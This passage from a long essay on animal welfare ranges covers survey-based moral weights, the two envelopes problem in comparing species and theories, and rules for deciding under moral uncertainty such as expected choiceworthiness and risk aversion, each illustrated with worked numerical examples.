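| Chimpanzee | 2 | 5 |
| Elephant | 1 | 7 |
| Pig | 5 | 35 |
| Cow | 3 | 50 |
| Chicken | 25 | 500 |
| Lobster | 60 | 4,000 |

Alexander recruited respondents through a post on Tumblr, and 80% of them already knew of moral arguments for eating beef rather than chicken. Tibbar used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* notes limitations in both samples. The surveys asked about moral value, so the answers may reflect lifespan, moral status or affection for a species as well as welfare ranges.

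Alexander's results seemed to support neuron counts, but that support depends on the survey used. In Budolfson and Spears's formula, 500 chickens per human implies an exponent of about 1.04, and 25 implies about 0.54. No positive exponent fits the elephant answers in Alexander's survey, because elephants have more neurons than humans but his respondents valued them less.

Better surveys would not show that the judgements are reliable. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) reviews evidence that mere species membership significantly shapes people's views about the moral status of humans. Shriver points out that ranking animals by cuteness would also match many intuitions, putting chimpanzees above pigs and pigs above shrimp.

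These doubts affect how to respond when a method gives animals unexpectedly high welfare ranges. Suppose the Moral Weight Project's assumptions implied that chickens and humans have roughly the same range. Rethink Priorities calls this the Equality Result and argues that it would not, by itself, be a good reason to reject hedonism or the use of proxies. On this view, someone who finds the result absurd needs an independent objection to one of the assumptions.

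Critics can reply that if the premises imply something very unlikely, at least one of them is probably false, even if nobody can yet say which. Philosophers often argue this way. Fischer himself rejects theories that put too high a value on friendship by appealing to the judgement that Tim's day of torture is bad for him.

The less likely a result seemed beforehand, the more it counts against the method that produced it. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives the method a 50% chance of being reliable and gives a 5% chance that a hen's welfare range is at least 0.3 of a human's. A reliable method would report a range that wide exactly when it was true, while an unreliable one would report it half the time regardless. After a report of 0.3 or more, the chance that the method is reliable falls to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.25) = 9%, and the chance that the hen's range is that wide rises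 from 5% to 14%. If this person had started with a 30% chance of a wide range instead of 5%, the chance that the method is reliable would fall only to 38%, and the chance of a wide range would rise to 56%.

Intuitions about hens are too unreliable to justify starting near 5%, so Rethink Priorities is right that a surprising result is not necessarily a good reason to reject the method. But the method rarely gives very low figures, so it would probably give a high figure for hens even if it were unreliable. A high figure therefore supports the method less than it would if the method could easily have given a low one.

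Some intuitions are also weaker evidence than others. In Tim's case, people judge a human life that they can partly imagine, using a feeling they have had in milder forms. Nobody knows enough to judge how a hen's worst pain compares with a person's. It is reasonable to give the judgement about Tim more weight, though defenders of objective list theories dispute even that judgement.

### Evidence for other theories of welfare

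Browning assumes hedonism, but her problem also affects anyone who thinks feelings are part of welfare. Desire theorists face it when they compare the strength of desires. Giving every individual's strongest preference the same value would again assume that individuals have similar capacities.

Schukraft's evolutionary argument is about the intensity of feelings, so it directly supports only hedonist estimates. List theorists can use it for the pleasure and pain on their lists, and desire theorists can use it if they count only felt desires. Dung's dimensions apply more widely. An animal that can imagine next week can have desires about it, so evidence of mental time travel is relevant to a desire-based range even if that ability has no effect on how intensely the animal feels.

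List theorists gain the most from tests of cognition. If knowledge is good in itself, a bee's ability to recognise objects may count directly towards its welfare range, without any inference about how strongly the bee feels. However, no experiment can show how much knowledge is worth compared with pleasure. List theorists have better evidence about which goods animals can have than hedonists have about intensity, but they rely more on intuition to weigh those goods. Budolfson and Spears's formula works with any of these theories if the proxy and the exponent suit the theory.

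A reliable measure of pain intensity would do the most to narrow the disagreement. Schukraft mentions evidence that gamma-band brain waves (fast electrical rhythms) may track differences in pain intensity in humans and other mammals. Researchers could check whether this signal predicts differences between people's pain ratings, and not only changes in one person's. They could then test whether painkillers reduce it in the same way in people and pigs, and whether the same brain mechanism produces it in both. If it passed these tests, the assumption of similar response would have much better support for this signal than for heart rate or squealing. Researchers would still need to rule out the possibility that a stronger signal simply reflects a larger brain, and the measure might not work for octopuses or insects, whose brains are organised very differently.

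Even a rough measure of pain intensity would be valuable to a hedonist. For an average mammal, exponents of 0 and 2 give welfare ranges that differ by a factor of 118,000, and a measure accurate to within a factor of ten would rule out most of that interval.

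## The two envelopes problem in comparing species and theories

In Budolfson and Spears's formula, an exponent of 0 makes a bird's welfare range as wide as a human's, and an exponent of 1 makes it 1/573 as wide. Someone who thinks the two exponents equally likely might average the results. In human units, the bird's average range is (1 + 1/573) ÷ 2, or about 0.5. In bird units, the human's average range is (1 + 573) ÷ 2 = 287, which makes the bird's about 0.0035 of the human's. Both calculations use the same evidence and probabilities, but the first answer is 144 times the second. This is a version of the two envelopes problem, which began as a puzzle about money.

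### The puzzle about money

A player picks one of two sealed envelopes, knowing only that one contains twice as much money as the other. Before opening it, she may switch. She reasons that if her envelope contains x, the other is equally likely to contain x/2 or 2x, so the other is worth (0.5 × x/2) + (0.5 × 2x) = 1.25x on average. She concludes that she should switch. But the same reasoning applies to the other envelope, so after switching she should switch back. Hoffmann (2022), in *Rationality applied*, counts at least 150 papers on the puzzle.

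To see the mistake, suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. If she holds the $10, she gains $10 by switching, and if she holds the $20, she loses $10, so on average she gains nothing. Her calculation went wrong because x stood for $10 when switching doubled her money and $20 when switching halved it. According to Clark and Shackel (2013), in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, everybody agrees on how to solve cases like this one, where the amount of money has an upper limit.

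Opening the envelope can give her a reason to switch or to stay. If she finds $100, the other envelope contains $50 or $200, but the two amounts may not be equally likely. If she knows that whoever filled the envelopes had only $250, the other one must contain $50. Whether she should switch depends on what she had reason to expect before she looked.

### Two elephants and a human

Some utilitarians had argued that if there is a modest chance that small brains count equally with large ones, insects should dominate our concern because there are so many of them. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, explains that this argument can be reversed. Large brains might instead count for far more than small ones, and since more would be at stake if they did, we should act as though they do.

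In Tomasik's main example, two elephants and a human are about to suffer the same temporary pain. One button spares the human and another spares both elephants, but there is time to press only one. For simplicity, he assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, a figure he now knows to be wrong. He gives a 50% chance that all three individuals count equally and a 50% chance that they count in proportion to their number of neurons.

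| | If all count equally | If neurons set the weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing both elephants, in human units | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Sparing the human, in units of two elephants | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Each option looks 1.25 times as good as the other.

Tomasik thinks the answer depends on whether the uncertainty is about facts or about morality. Suppose someone cares only about happiness and measures it by how fast neurons fire in certain parts of the brain. They know the figure for humans but not for elephants, and think two elephants together are equally likely to have half as much happiness as one human or twice as much. Since the human figure is known, they can set it at 1, which gives the two elephants an expected total of 1.25. Creating two happy elephants really is better in expectation than creating one happy human.

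Now suppose this person knows all the facts about brains but is unsure which moral view is correct. Multiplying all the values in a utilitarian theory by 1,000 doesn't change its recommendations, so the size of the numbers has no meaning outside the theory. But multiplying the values of just one theory changes the average across theories. If we multiply the values of the view that weights individuals by neurons by 1,000, sparing the human is worth (0.5 × 1,000) + (0.5 × 1) = 500.5, and sparing the elephants is worth (0.5 × 500) + (0.5 × 2) = 251. Tomasik sees no principled way to choose the multiplier, so he warns against averaging moral weights when the uncertainty is moral and prefers to model a bargain between the competing views.

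The source of the trouble is clearer in a formula adapted from one by a commenter on St. Jules (2024), *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*:

animals' expected value ÷ human's expected value = (p₁h₁r₁ + p₂h₂r₂) ÷ (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two views, and r₁ and r₂ are how much the animals count relative to the human on each. The human's value is h₁ on the first view and h₂ on the second, measured in a unit that the views share. If h₁ and h₂ are equal, the elephants count 1.25 times as much as the human. If instead the elephants' value is 1 on both views, the human's is 0.5 on one and 2 on the other, and the elephants count 0.8 times as much. Better evidence about brains can improve the estimates of p and r, but the answer also depends on the ratio of h₁ to h₂.

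### Karnofsky's two methods

This choice can determine where a foundation's money goes. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) contrasts an "animal-inclusive" view, on which a chicken counts for at least 1% as much as a human, with a "human-centric" view, on which it counts for nothing.

His method A uses an improved human life as the unit. An improved chicken life is then worth at least 0.01 on the animal-inclusive view and 0 on the other. At even odds, chickens have an expected weight of at least 0.005, so a grant that improves 300,000 chicken lives beats one that improves 1,000 human lives to the same degree. Even a 10% chance that the animal-inclusive view is right gives a chicken a weight of 0.001, which would probably still justify spending a great deal on chickens because they are so cheap to help.

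Under method B, the unit is an improved chicken life. An improved human life is then worth at most 100 on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric one. The astronomical number dominates the average, so nearly all the money would go to people even if the human-centric view had only a 10% chance of being right. If chickens might count for exactly nothing, the calculation also involves dividing by zero. St. Jules takes this as one reason to avoid chicken units.

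Karnofsky found method A more intuitive because more seems to be at stake if animals matter. But he had no principle for choosing it, and he thought the two views might be "philosophically incommensurable", with no conversion rate between them. He also noted that some people hold the human-centric view because they distrust explicit guesses about moral weights. Including their view in an expected-value calculation based on such guesses assumes that their distrust is misplaced.

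Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has not adopted a common unit. Its *Worldview Diversification* rejects even the value of saving a human life as a common unit, because people with different worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much it matters. It acknowledges that this position is controversial in philosophy.

### Averages that do not invert

Both methods are arithmetically correct. They disagree because averaging ratios and then inverting the result gives a different answer from inverting the ratios and then averaging. If a chicken's range is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5 times a human's, it averages 1.25 times the human's, and the human's range also averages 1.25 times the chicken's. For positive quantities, the product of the two averages is always more than 1 unless the ratio is certain. Choosing one species as the unit therefore favours the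 other, and the effect grows with the uncertainty.

The choice of unit can make a large difference to real estimates. In a comment on Shiller (2024), *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Vasco Grilo reduced the Moral Weight Project's models to two possibilities. He gave a probability of 1/12 to a human's welfare range being 389 times a chicken's, the figure based on neuron counts, and 11/12 to its being 3.01 times, the inverse of the project's median. If the human's range is fixed at 1, the chicken's expected range is 0.305. If the chicken's is fixed at 1, the human's expected range is 35.2, which puts the chicken's at 0.028 of the human's.

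Grilo suggested using the geometric mean, which gives about 0.22 with either unit. St. Jules objected that the geometric mean does not track expected value, which a funder needs in order to maximise expected welfare. The geometric mean also drops to zero if there is any chance that the chicken has no welfare range at all.

### The case for fixing the human value

The Moral Weight Project sets the human welfare range at 1 in every simulation run, so it averages welfare ranges in human units. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities defends this choice by separating three difficulties that people tend to conflate.

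The "pinning problem" is the mistake of the player with the envelopes. She named an unknown amount and used it as a unit, although the name stood for different amounts in the cases she was comparing.

The "ratio incorporation problem" arises when we learn how two things compare but not which of our earlier estimates to change. Suppose an oracle tells a donor that a tuberculosis charity is either ten times as good as a lead-removal charity or half as good, with equal probability. If the donor fixes the lead charity's value at 1, the tuberculosis charity has an expected value of (10 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 5.25 and looks much better. If the donor instead fixes the tuberculosis charity's value at 1, the lead charity has an expected value of (0.1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.05 and looks slightly better. The ratios alone therefore do not determine which charity to choose.

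Two scales may have no common unit, which Shiller calls the "metric locality problem". We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because the scales agree at −40° and we know the relative size of their degrees, but nobody can say how many euros equal 80 degrees Fahrenheit. Asking whether Nigel Richards is better at Scrabble than Magnus Carlsen is at chess makes more sense, but there may still be no answer. If two moral theories lack a common unit in either of these ways, averaging their numbers is meaningless.

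Shiller argues that the project avoids all three difficulties because two points on its scale mean the same thing in every model. Zero is the value of not existing as a welfare subject, and 1 is the human capacity for welfare. New information about the ratio between humans and chickens therefore changes the estimate for chickens, while the human value stays at 1.

He justifies this by appealing to introspection. A pricked finger hurts as much as it does, whatever the correct theory of how neurons relate to pain. Someone with a migraine who learned the true ratio between human and chicken suffering should not feel any better or worse. The project's models are also meant to be rival hypotheses about a fact, namely how strongly animals feel, and not rival views about what matters. On Tomasik's own account, this kind of uncertainty is harmless. (The higher-lower pleasures model is an exception,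 since the project gave it a moral justification, but Shiller says that removing it would not change the results much.)

St. Jules makes a similar argument using water. When people discovered that ice is water, liquid water did not become less important to them. They learned that the world had more water than they had thought. In the same way, if we discovered that hens suffer intensely, we would learn that the world contains more suffering than we had thought, but human suffering would matter as much as before.

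This is a good reason to set h₁ equal to h₂ if there is a fact about how much a hen's injury hurts, but a weaker one if there may be no such fact. Tomasik and Carl Shulman suggest that "suffering" is partly a moral term, so deciding which physical states count as suffering is partly deciding what to care about. A shrimp's state might resemble human pain in some respects and not in others, with no further fact about how bad it is. Choosing between models would then be partly a moral choice, and the problem of scaling would return. Shiller finds this view more plausible for insects than for chickens. The defence is therefore weakest for small invertebrates, whose figures depend most on the mean.

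### The visiting alien

A commenter who writes as titotal objected that an alien could use Shiller's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a human and an alien meet in space after an accident has left their companions drifting away in different directions, and together they can rescue only one. For the sake of argument, welfare is proportional to the number of neurons. The human thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25% chance that they have ten times as many and a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many. In human units, the alien companion is worth 0.5 + 2.5 + 0.025 = 3.025 on average, so the human wants to rescue the alien companion. By the same reasoning, the alien wants to rescue the human companion. According to titotal, they should obviously save whichever companion is closer.

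Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that such reasoning leads to a predictable loss. In his example, someone with amnesia cannot remember any pleasure or pain. They have no reason to favour humans or aliens, so they would agree to help a human instead of an alien in return for a penny. Then they experience human life again and adopt it as their unit of value. Helping the alien now looks more valuable, so they pay two pennies to switch back. They lose a penny overall, whatever human experience turns out to be like.

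In the discussion under Shiller's article, St. Jules replied that nobody is in this position, because people understand welfare through their own experience from the start. This deals with the lost penny but not the symmetry, since aliens would also start from their own experience. St. Jules accepts that the human and the alien would disagree, and thinks this is reasonable because neither knows what it is like to be the other.

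Shiller's own reply is that the loss is predictable only if the person has strange expectations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person with amnesia thinks human and alien pain are each equally likely to have an intensity of 1, 2 or 4, independently of each other. Both average 2.33, so neither species looks more important. The person should favour the alien if human pain turns out to be 1 or 2, and the human if it turns out to be 4, so no loss is predictable. The person would favour the alien at every possible level of human pain only if they had expected alien pain to be more intense to begin with, or had given every particular level a probability of zero.

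This makes the reasoning consistent, but it adds a step the project does not take. Someone who uses their own pain as evidence in this way has to ask whether it is more or less intense than they should have expected before feeling any. If it is more intense, animals tend to count for less relative to humans than they otherwise would. Finnveden had never seen anyone attempt this comparison, and he suspects this is because it makes no sense.

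The commenter whose formula appears above raises a related doubt, using the example of a robot that knows every theory of welfare but has never felt anything. The robot could work out that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, but no absolute amount of pain would surprise it. If our theories also give only relative amounts of pain, feeling a pain cannot show that h₁ equals h₂, and there may be reasons to think they differ.

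For example, suppose two theories agree that a brain with a million neurons has one unit of welfare, but welfare rises in proportion to the number of neurons on the first theory and with its square on the second. A human then has 86,000 units on the first theory and about 7.4 billion on the second. At even odds, a chicken's expected welfare is about 0.0000066 of a human's, because the second theory dominates the calculation. If we instead set the human's welfare to be the same on both theories, the chicken's expected welfare is about 0.0013 of the human's, nearly 200 times as much.

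St. Jules replies that both theories are attempts to explain human experience, so we should scale them to fit it. Similarly, physicists who moved from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's could still compare the two using the observations both had to explain. St. Jules's approach is the better one for hedonists, because they know human pain from experience, whereas the claim that a million neurons produce one unit of welfare is a guess about a creature whose experiences nobody has had. But the reply relies on our starting from human experience, so it gives the alien no reason to agree.

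### How well people know their own pain

Another critic of St. Jules pointed out that people have direct access only to their own feelings, not to those of humans in general. Suppose two people have headaches and there is one painkiller. Each thinks the other's pain is equally likely to be twice or half as intense as their own, so each values the other's relief at 1.25 times their own and insists that the other take the pill. Altruists who reasoned like this would keep making mistakes.

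The critic also doubts our memory of pain. Few people are in severe pain while they think about moral weights, so most must rely on memory. Their past pain may have been better or worse than they remember. More is at stake if it was worse, so under the usual calculation they should act as though it was. The critic does not accept these conclusions and takes them as signs that the calculation is flawed. St. Jules agrees with most of this.

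A unit has to stay the same from one hypothesis to the next, but nobody needs to remember its size accurately, so poor memory is less of a problem than it might seem. If a hen's pain is a third as intense as a human's, that ratio stays the same even if everyone remembers pain as half as bad as it was.

The hypothesis that large brains contain many conscious subsystems raises a more serious difficulty, because it implies that humans have more welfare than they can report. St. Jules would still use the welfare that people can access as the unit, and would count any subsystems as additional individuals. A small chance of a vast number of subsystems could then dominate the result. St. Jules regards how to count overlapping subsystems as a moral question, and thinks it would be fanatical to favour humans because of a tiny probability.

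### Several human units

Shiller's defence assumes that only pleasure and pain matter. St. Jules also thinks that human welfare should be the unit, but grants that no single human unit works for someone who is unsure which theory of welfare is true.

Suppose a human pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a considered preference, such as a wish to finish a book. If we fix the value of the pain, the preference is worth 1.25 times as much as the pain on average. If we fix the value of the preference, the pain is worth 1.25 times as much as the preference on average. The same person experiences both directly, so introspection gives no reason to fix one rather than the other. The same applies to pleasure, choices and objective goods such as friendship. St. Jules is even unsure how some of their own past pains compare with one another.

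Shiller thinks that theories can sometimes share a unit if they value the same thing for the same reasons. He imagines a theory, "hedonism+", which agrees with hedonism about pleasure and pain but also values autonomy. We can let pain count equally on both theories and infer the value of autonomy from how much pain would be worth accepting for it under hedonism+.

Keeping pain fixed gives a different answer from keeping the whole human range fixed. Take a hen whose hedonic range is 10, against 100 for a human. Suppose there is an even chance that hedonism is true and that an objective list theory is true on which other goods and bads widen the human range but add nothing to the hen's. Her expected range, as a fraction of the human's, is then:

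| What stays the same on both theories | List triples the human range | List widens it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| The human range as a whole | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| The value of pleasure and pain | 0.05 | 0.018 |

The top row averages two fractions, such as 0.1 and 0.033. The bottom row divides the hen's 10 units by the human's expected range, such as (100 + 300) ÷ 2 = 200. If pain is the common unit, the list theory has more influence because humans have more at stake if it is true.

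Linch worried that this method would let extreme theories dominate the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that virtue and similar goods make the human range 10,000 times as wide as hedonists think. The human's expected range is then about 10,100, and the hen's relative range falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Shiller accepts that theories with more at stake should get more weight, and suggests that anyone who dislikes the result should change how they decide under uncertainty. A hedonist or list theorist who agrees with Fischer about Tortured Tim could also reply that a multiplier of 10,000 should be given a probability much lower than 1%.

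Pain is also a convincing common unit only between theories on which it is bad for similar reasons. Hedonists think pain is bad because of how it feels, while many desire theorists think it is bad because the sufferer wants it to stop. Shiller believes most people's views about human suffering are close enough that this doesn't matter much.

St. Jules instead proposes making the comparison separately in each human unit, then combining the results with a method that does not need a common unit. Chickens may do fairly well in all of these comparisons. Suppose that for any level of value a human might have, a chicken is at least half as likely to have a hundredth of that level. The chicken's expected value is then at least 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of the human's, whichever human unit we use. St. Jules thinks this is a cautious estimate for suffering, since chickens have a decent chance of being able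 to suffer at least half as intensely as people.

The condition is harder to meet if humans might have enormous goods that chickens cannot have. Suppose a human's value is 1 with 90% probability and 1,000 with 10% probability, while a chicken's is 0.3 either way. The chicken's expected value is then 0.3 ÷ 100.9, or about 0.003, of the human's, which is below the supposed minimum. So even this result depends partly on how much value goods such as friendship and knowledge can add to a human life.

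### The multiplier argument

People who favour animal charities often argue that their conclusion holds even under a lot of uncertainty. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* quotes Karnofsky's observation that even if a human counts 10 to 100 times as much as a chicken, hen campaigns do 100 to 1,000 times as much good per dollar as top health charities. It can also seem that if hen campaigns are 100 times as good on some set of assumptions, they are the better choice unless those assumptions have less than a 1% chance of being true.

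*Multiplier Arguments are often flawed*, published in 2024 by a donor known as AGB, explains what is wrong with this inference. Suppose programmes A and B are each equally likely to produce 1 or 1,000 units of value per dollar, independently of each other. There is a 25% chance that B is 1,000 times as good as A, and the expected ratio of B's value to A's is about 250.5, so the multiplier argument favours B. But the programmes have identical prospects, so the expected gain from switching from A to B is zero. The argument works only if A has the same value on every set of assumptions.

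AGB doubts that this is true of saving human lives. AGB is unsure whether the people whom health charities save have more pleasure than pain, but is much more confident that they want to live. If hedonism were true, their wish to live would not count in itself, and most of AGB's reason for donating would disappear. With illustrative figures for the good that each kind of charity does:

| | Global health | Animal welfare |
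|---|---|---|
| If hedonism is true | 1 | 500 |
| If hedonism is false | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average at even odds | 500.5 | 250.5 |

Global health comes out twice as good, even though there is a 50% chance that animal charities are 500 times as good.

Shiller replied that rejecting hedonism need not make pain matter any less. If pain matters just as much on the alternative theory, and human flourishing matters too, animal charities are worth 500 on both theories. The averages are then 500.5 for global health and 500 for animal welfare. AGB's bottom-right figure of 1 requires either that an animal's pain matters 500 times less if hedonism is false, or that the two rows use different units.

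St. Jules replied to AGB that animal charities could still do a lot of good if hedonism is false, because chickens probably have conscious desires that may be a modest fraction as strong as human ones. St. Jules added that if attention measures the strength of a desire, severe pain matters a great deal on desire theories too, because it takes attention away from everything else.

AGB replied that a dental procedure had failed because AGB kept flinching despite wanting to stay still. The pain took over without reflecting what AGB really preferred. St. Jules distinguished this kind of reflex from being unable to stop thinking about something, as in grief, and thinks only the latter is relevant to welfare. AGB also suspected that St. Jules favoured attention because it is easier to measure. The dental example shows that not everything that seizes attention is a preference, but it doesn't show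 that a hen's desire to escape pain is weak.

The figure of 1,000 for global health is high, but it need not conflict with Fischer's argument that other goods widen the human range by less than a factor of ten, because the value of a saved year of life can grow by a much larger factor than the range does. If a year contains 1 unit of net pleasure and 49 units of other goods, it is worth 1 unit under hedonism and 50 under a list theory, even if the human range only doubles or triples. The year's pleasures and pains would have to cancel out almost exactly for its value to rise a thousandfold.

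Suppose health charities are worth 1 if hedonism is true and 50 if it is false, while animal charities are worth 500 in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, animal charities are worth 500 on average and health charities 25.5. But AGB thinks animal charities are only about 3.3 times as valuable as global health under hedonism, after comparing them with advocacy that raises money for health charities and using a lower estimate of what further farm campaigns would achieve. With 3.3 in place of 500, global health is worth nearly eight times as much on average.

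## Ways of combining theories of welfare, compared on one decision

A donor who takes several theories of welfare seriously still has to choose where to give. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding under moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral or evaluative theory is true. They developed most of these rules for whole moral theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantianism, but a utilitarian who is unsure only about what welfare is can use them too. Applying each rule to the same decision shows where their results differ.

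Suppose a donor can use the same sum of money to provide one healthy year of human life or to keep 100 hens in a barn instead of cages for a year. If hedonism is true and a hen's range is 0.3 of a human's, the reform is worth 0.25 × 0.3 × 100 = 7.5 healthy human years. The donor gives hedonism and an objective list theory a 50% chance each. On the list theory, non-hedonic goods and bads make the human range k times as wide as its hedonic part and add nothing to the hen's range.

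We also assume that the value of a healthy human year grows in proportion to the human range. If the year is worth 1 under hedonism, it is then worth k on the list theory, and the hen reform is still worth 7.5. This is a simplification, since the year's value can grow by a much larger factor than the range does. If it does, k in the calculations below should stand for the factor by which the year's value grows.

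Both theories rank the hens first if k is below 7.5, but they differ if k is higher. Fischer's argument about Tortured Tim implies that k is at most about 3, or 10 to be cautious, while some interpretations of the experience machine allow much higher values.

### Acting on a single theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule of acting on whichever theory one finds most credible. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories. If the donor leans even slightly towards hedonism, the money goes to the hens. If she leans towards the list theory, it goes to the hens when k is below 7.5 and to people when k is above 7.5. If she finds the two theories equally credible, the rule needs a tie-breaker.

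*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) objects that the result depends on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose the donor has 40% credence in hedonism and 20% in each of three list theories, with k at 20, 50 and 100. Hedonism is her favourite, so the hens get the money, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that people should get it. If she counted the three list theories as one, people would get the money.

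Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule, proposed counting two versions as one theory only if a person is certain that they will never imply different choices. But this divides theories so finely that someone could follow a theory with 2% credence when 98 versions of a rival, with 1% credence each, all imply the opposite choice.

My Favourite Option avoids this problem by choosing whichever option is most likely to be right. Like My Favourite Theory, it still ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Susan, who thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is as likely to matter as not and has three options. One is right if it matters and extremely wrong if it doesn't, another is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, but My Favourite Option rejects it because Susan is certain that it is not the right one.

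Gustafsson raises a further problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. These rules can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory than the opposite choices. In an invented example, someone following My Favourite Option divides their credence equally between hedonism, a desire theory and a list theory, and receives three offers. Each offer makes them 6 units worse off on one theory, a different one each time, and 2 units better off on each of the other two. Each offer is therefore better on two of the three theories, so they accept all three and end up 2 units worse off on every theory.

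### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The choiceworthiness of an option, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For a utilitarian donor, it is the amount of welfare the option produces. The rule that MacAskill and colleagues favour is to average choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by credence, and choose the option with the highest result:

expected choiceworthiness = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + …

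Here p is the credence in each theory and v is the option's value on it.

Their main argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. People can assign a probability to a theory of welfare even though it is either necessarily true or necessarily false, just as they can to a claim about the thousandth decimal digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7.

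Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find the comparison less convincing because gamblers can measure every outcome in dollars, whereas theories may have no unit in common. This matters in the hen decision because the donor can put the two theories on one scale in different ways. She can hold the human range constant, so that a healthy year is worth 1 on both theories and the hens are worth 7.5 on the first and 7.5 ÷ k on the second. Or she can hold the value of pleasure and pain constant, so that the hens are worth 7.5 on both and the year is worth 1 on the first and k on the second.

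| k | Human range constant: year | Human range constant: hens | Pain constant: year | Pain constant: hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.0 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 14 | 1 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 7.5 |

If the human range is held constant, the hens average 3.75 × (1 + 1/k). This is more than 3.75 for any k, so the hens always have the higher average. If pain is held constant instead, the year averages (1 + k) ÷ 2, which is higher than the hens' average once k exceeds 14.

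In both calculations, a theory the donor thinks unlikely can decide the result. When k is 50, the first calculation favors the hens once her credence in hedonism reaches about 12%, and the second favors people once her credence in the list theory reaches a little over 13%.

If she cannot choose between the units, she could treat the choice as a further uncertainty, as MacAskill and colleagues suggest for a different case. She would split her credence in the list theory equally between a version that agrees with hedonism about the human range and one that agrees with it about pain. The year is then worth 0.75 + 0.25k and the hens 5.625 + 1.875/k, so the year is worth more once k exceeds about 20. The threshold would be 14 using only the pain version and infinite using only the other. The combined threshold is closer to 14 because more is at stake on the pain version, which gives it more influence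 on the average.

### Domination by extreme theories

That influence has no limit. With pain held constant, the rule favors people whenever the credence in the list theory multiplied by (k − 1) exceeds 6.5. A credence of 0.7% is enough if k is 1,000, and a credence of 1 in 150,000 is enough if k is a million. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this feature, known as fanaticism, makes the rule much less plausible than rivals that lack it.

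MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is a problem for all decisions. A tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would also dominate an ordinary expected-value calculation, and they expect that whatever solves the problem in ordinary cases will also solve it for moral uncertainty. Baker doubts this. Some decision theorists would limit how much any outcome can matter to a rational person, but a person who is unsure about morality has to take the moral theories as they are, and some of them set no limit. Baker's example is the view that each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. A list theory on which knowledge benefits people without limit would cause the same problem.

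Theories with infinite stakes cause a worse problem. Suppose that, on one objective list theory, no amount of pleasure can make up for the loss of wisdom. If pain is held constant, a human year that contains any wisdom is then infinitely valuable, and even the slightest credence in this theory determines the donor's choice. If the donor also gives some credence to a theory on which the same year is infinitely bad, the year's expected value is undefined and the donor can't use the rule to choose.

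MacAskill and colleagues suggest that one could instead give the higher good the same value on both theories and treat the lower one as infinitesimal. In the hen decision, this means holding the human range constant. The year is then worth 1 on both theories, while the hens are worth 7.5 under hedonism and almost nothing on the list theory. At even odds, the hens average 3.75 and outweigh the year, so how fanatical the rule is in this case depends on the choice of unit.

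### Attitudes to risk

The calculations so far are risk-neutral. MacAskill and colleagues are open to some risk aversion, as long as people treat moral and empirical uncertainty alike. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck distinguishes three attitudes called risk aversion and applies them to a choice between helping 1,000 people, a million chickens and 100 million shrimp. The example assumes that people are certain to be sentient, while chickens have a 90% chance of being sentient and shrimp have a 10% chance.

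Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes gives extra weight to the possibility that vast numbers of shrimp are suffering. This makes the case for helping shrimp rather than people stronger than it is when maximising expected value. Someone who most wants to avoid achieving nothing gives extra weight to the 90% chance that money spent on shrimp does no good. Someone who avoids relying on probabilities with little evidence behind them would help people or pay for research on shrimp.

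Clatterbuck models the wish to avoid achieving nothing by adapting a formula from Lara Buchak. One starts from the smallest difference an option might make and adds the extra good it might do, multiplied by the square of its probability. Helping the shrimp would do a million units of good if they are sentient. That is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 units in expectation but only 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 after the adjustment, less than the 40,000 from helping people. The chickens come first either way, with 1.8 million units in expectation and 1.62 million after the adjustment. (Clatterbuck gives 810,000 for the second figure, which is an arithmetical slip.)

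Critics object that a person with this attitude cares about being the one who makes a difference rather than about how well things go. Clatterbuck replies that one can reasonably care about how many possible futures an action improves, as well as about the average improvement. Clatterbuck and Fischer return to the topic in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (*Ethics*, 2024).

The same formula works for uncertainty about theories of welfare. With pain held constant, the hen reform is certain to be worth 7.5, while the human year is worth at least 1 and has a 50% chance of being worth k. The year's adjusted value is 1 + 0.25 × (k − 1), so k now has to exceed 27, instead of 14, for the year to be worth more than the reform. With the human range held constant, the year is certain to be worth 1 and the reform's value is uncertain. The adjustment lowers the reform's value from at least 3.75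 to at least 1.875, which is still more than the year's. Risk aversion therefore counts against whichever option has the uncertain value, which depends on the choice of unit.

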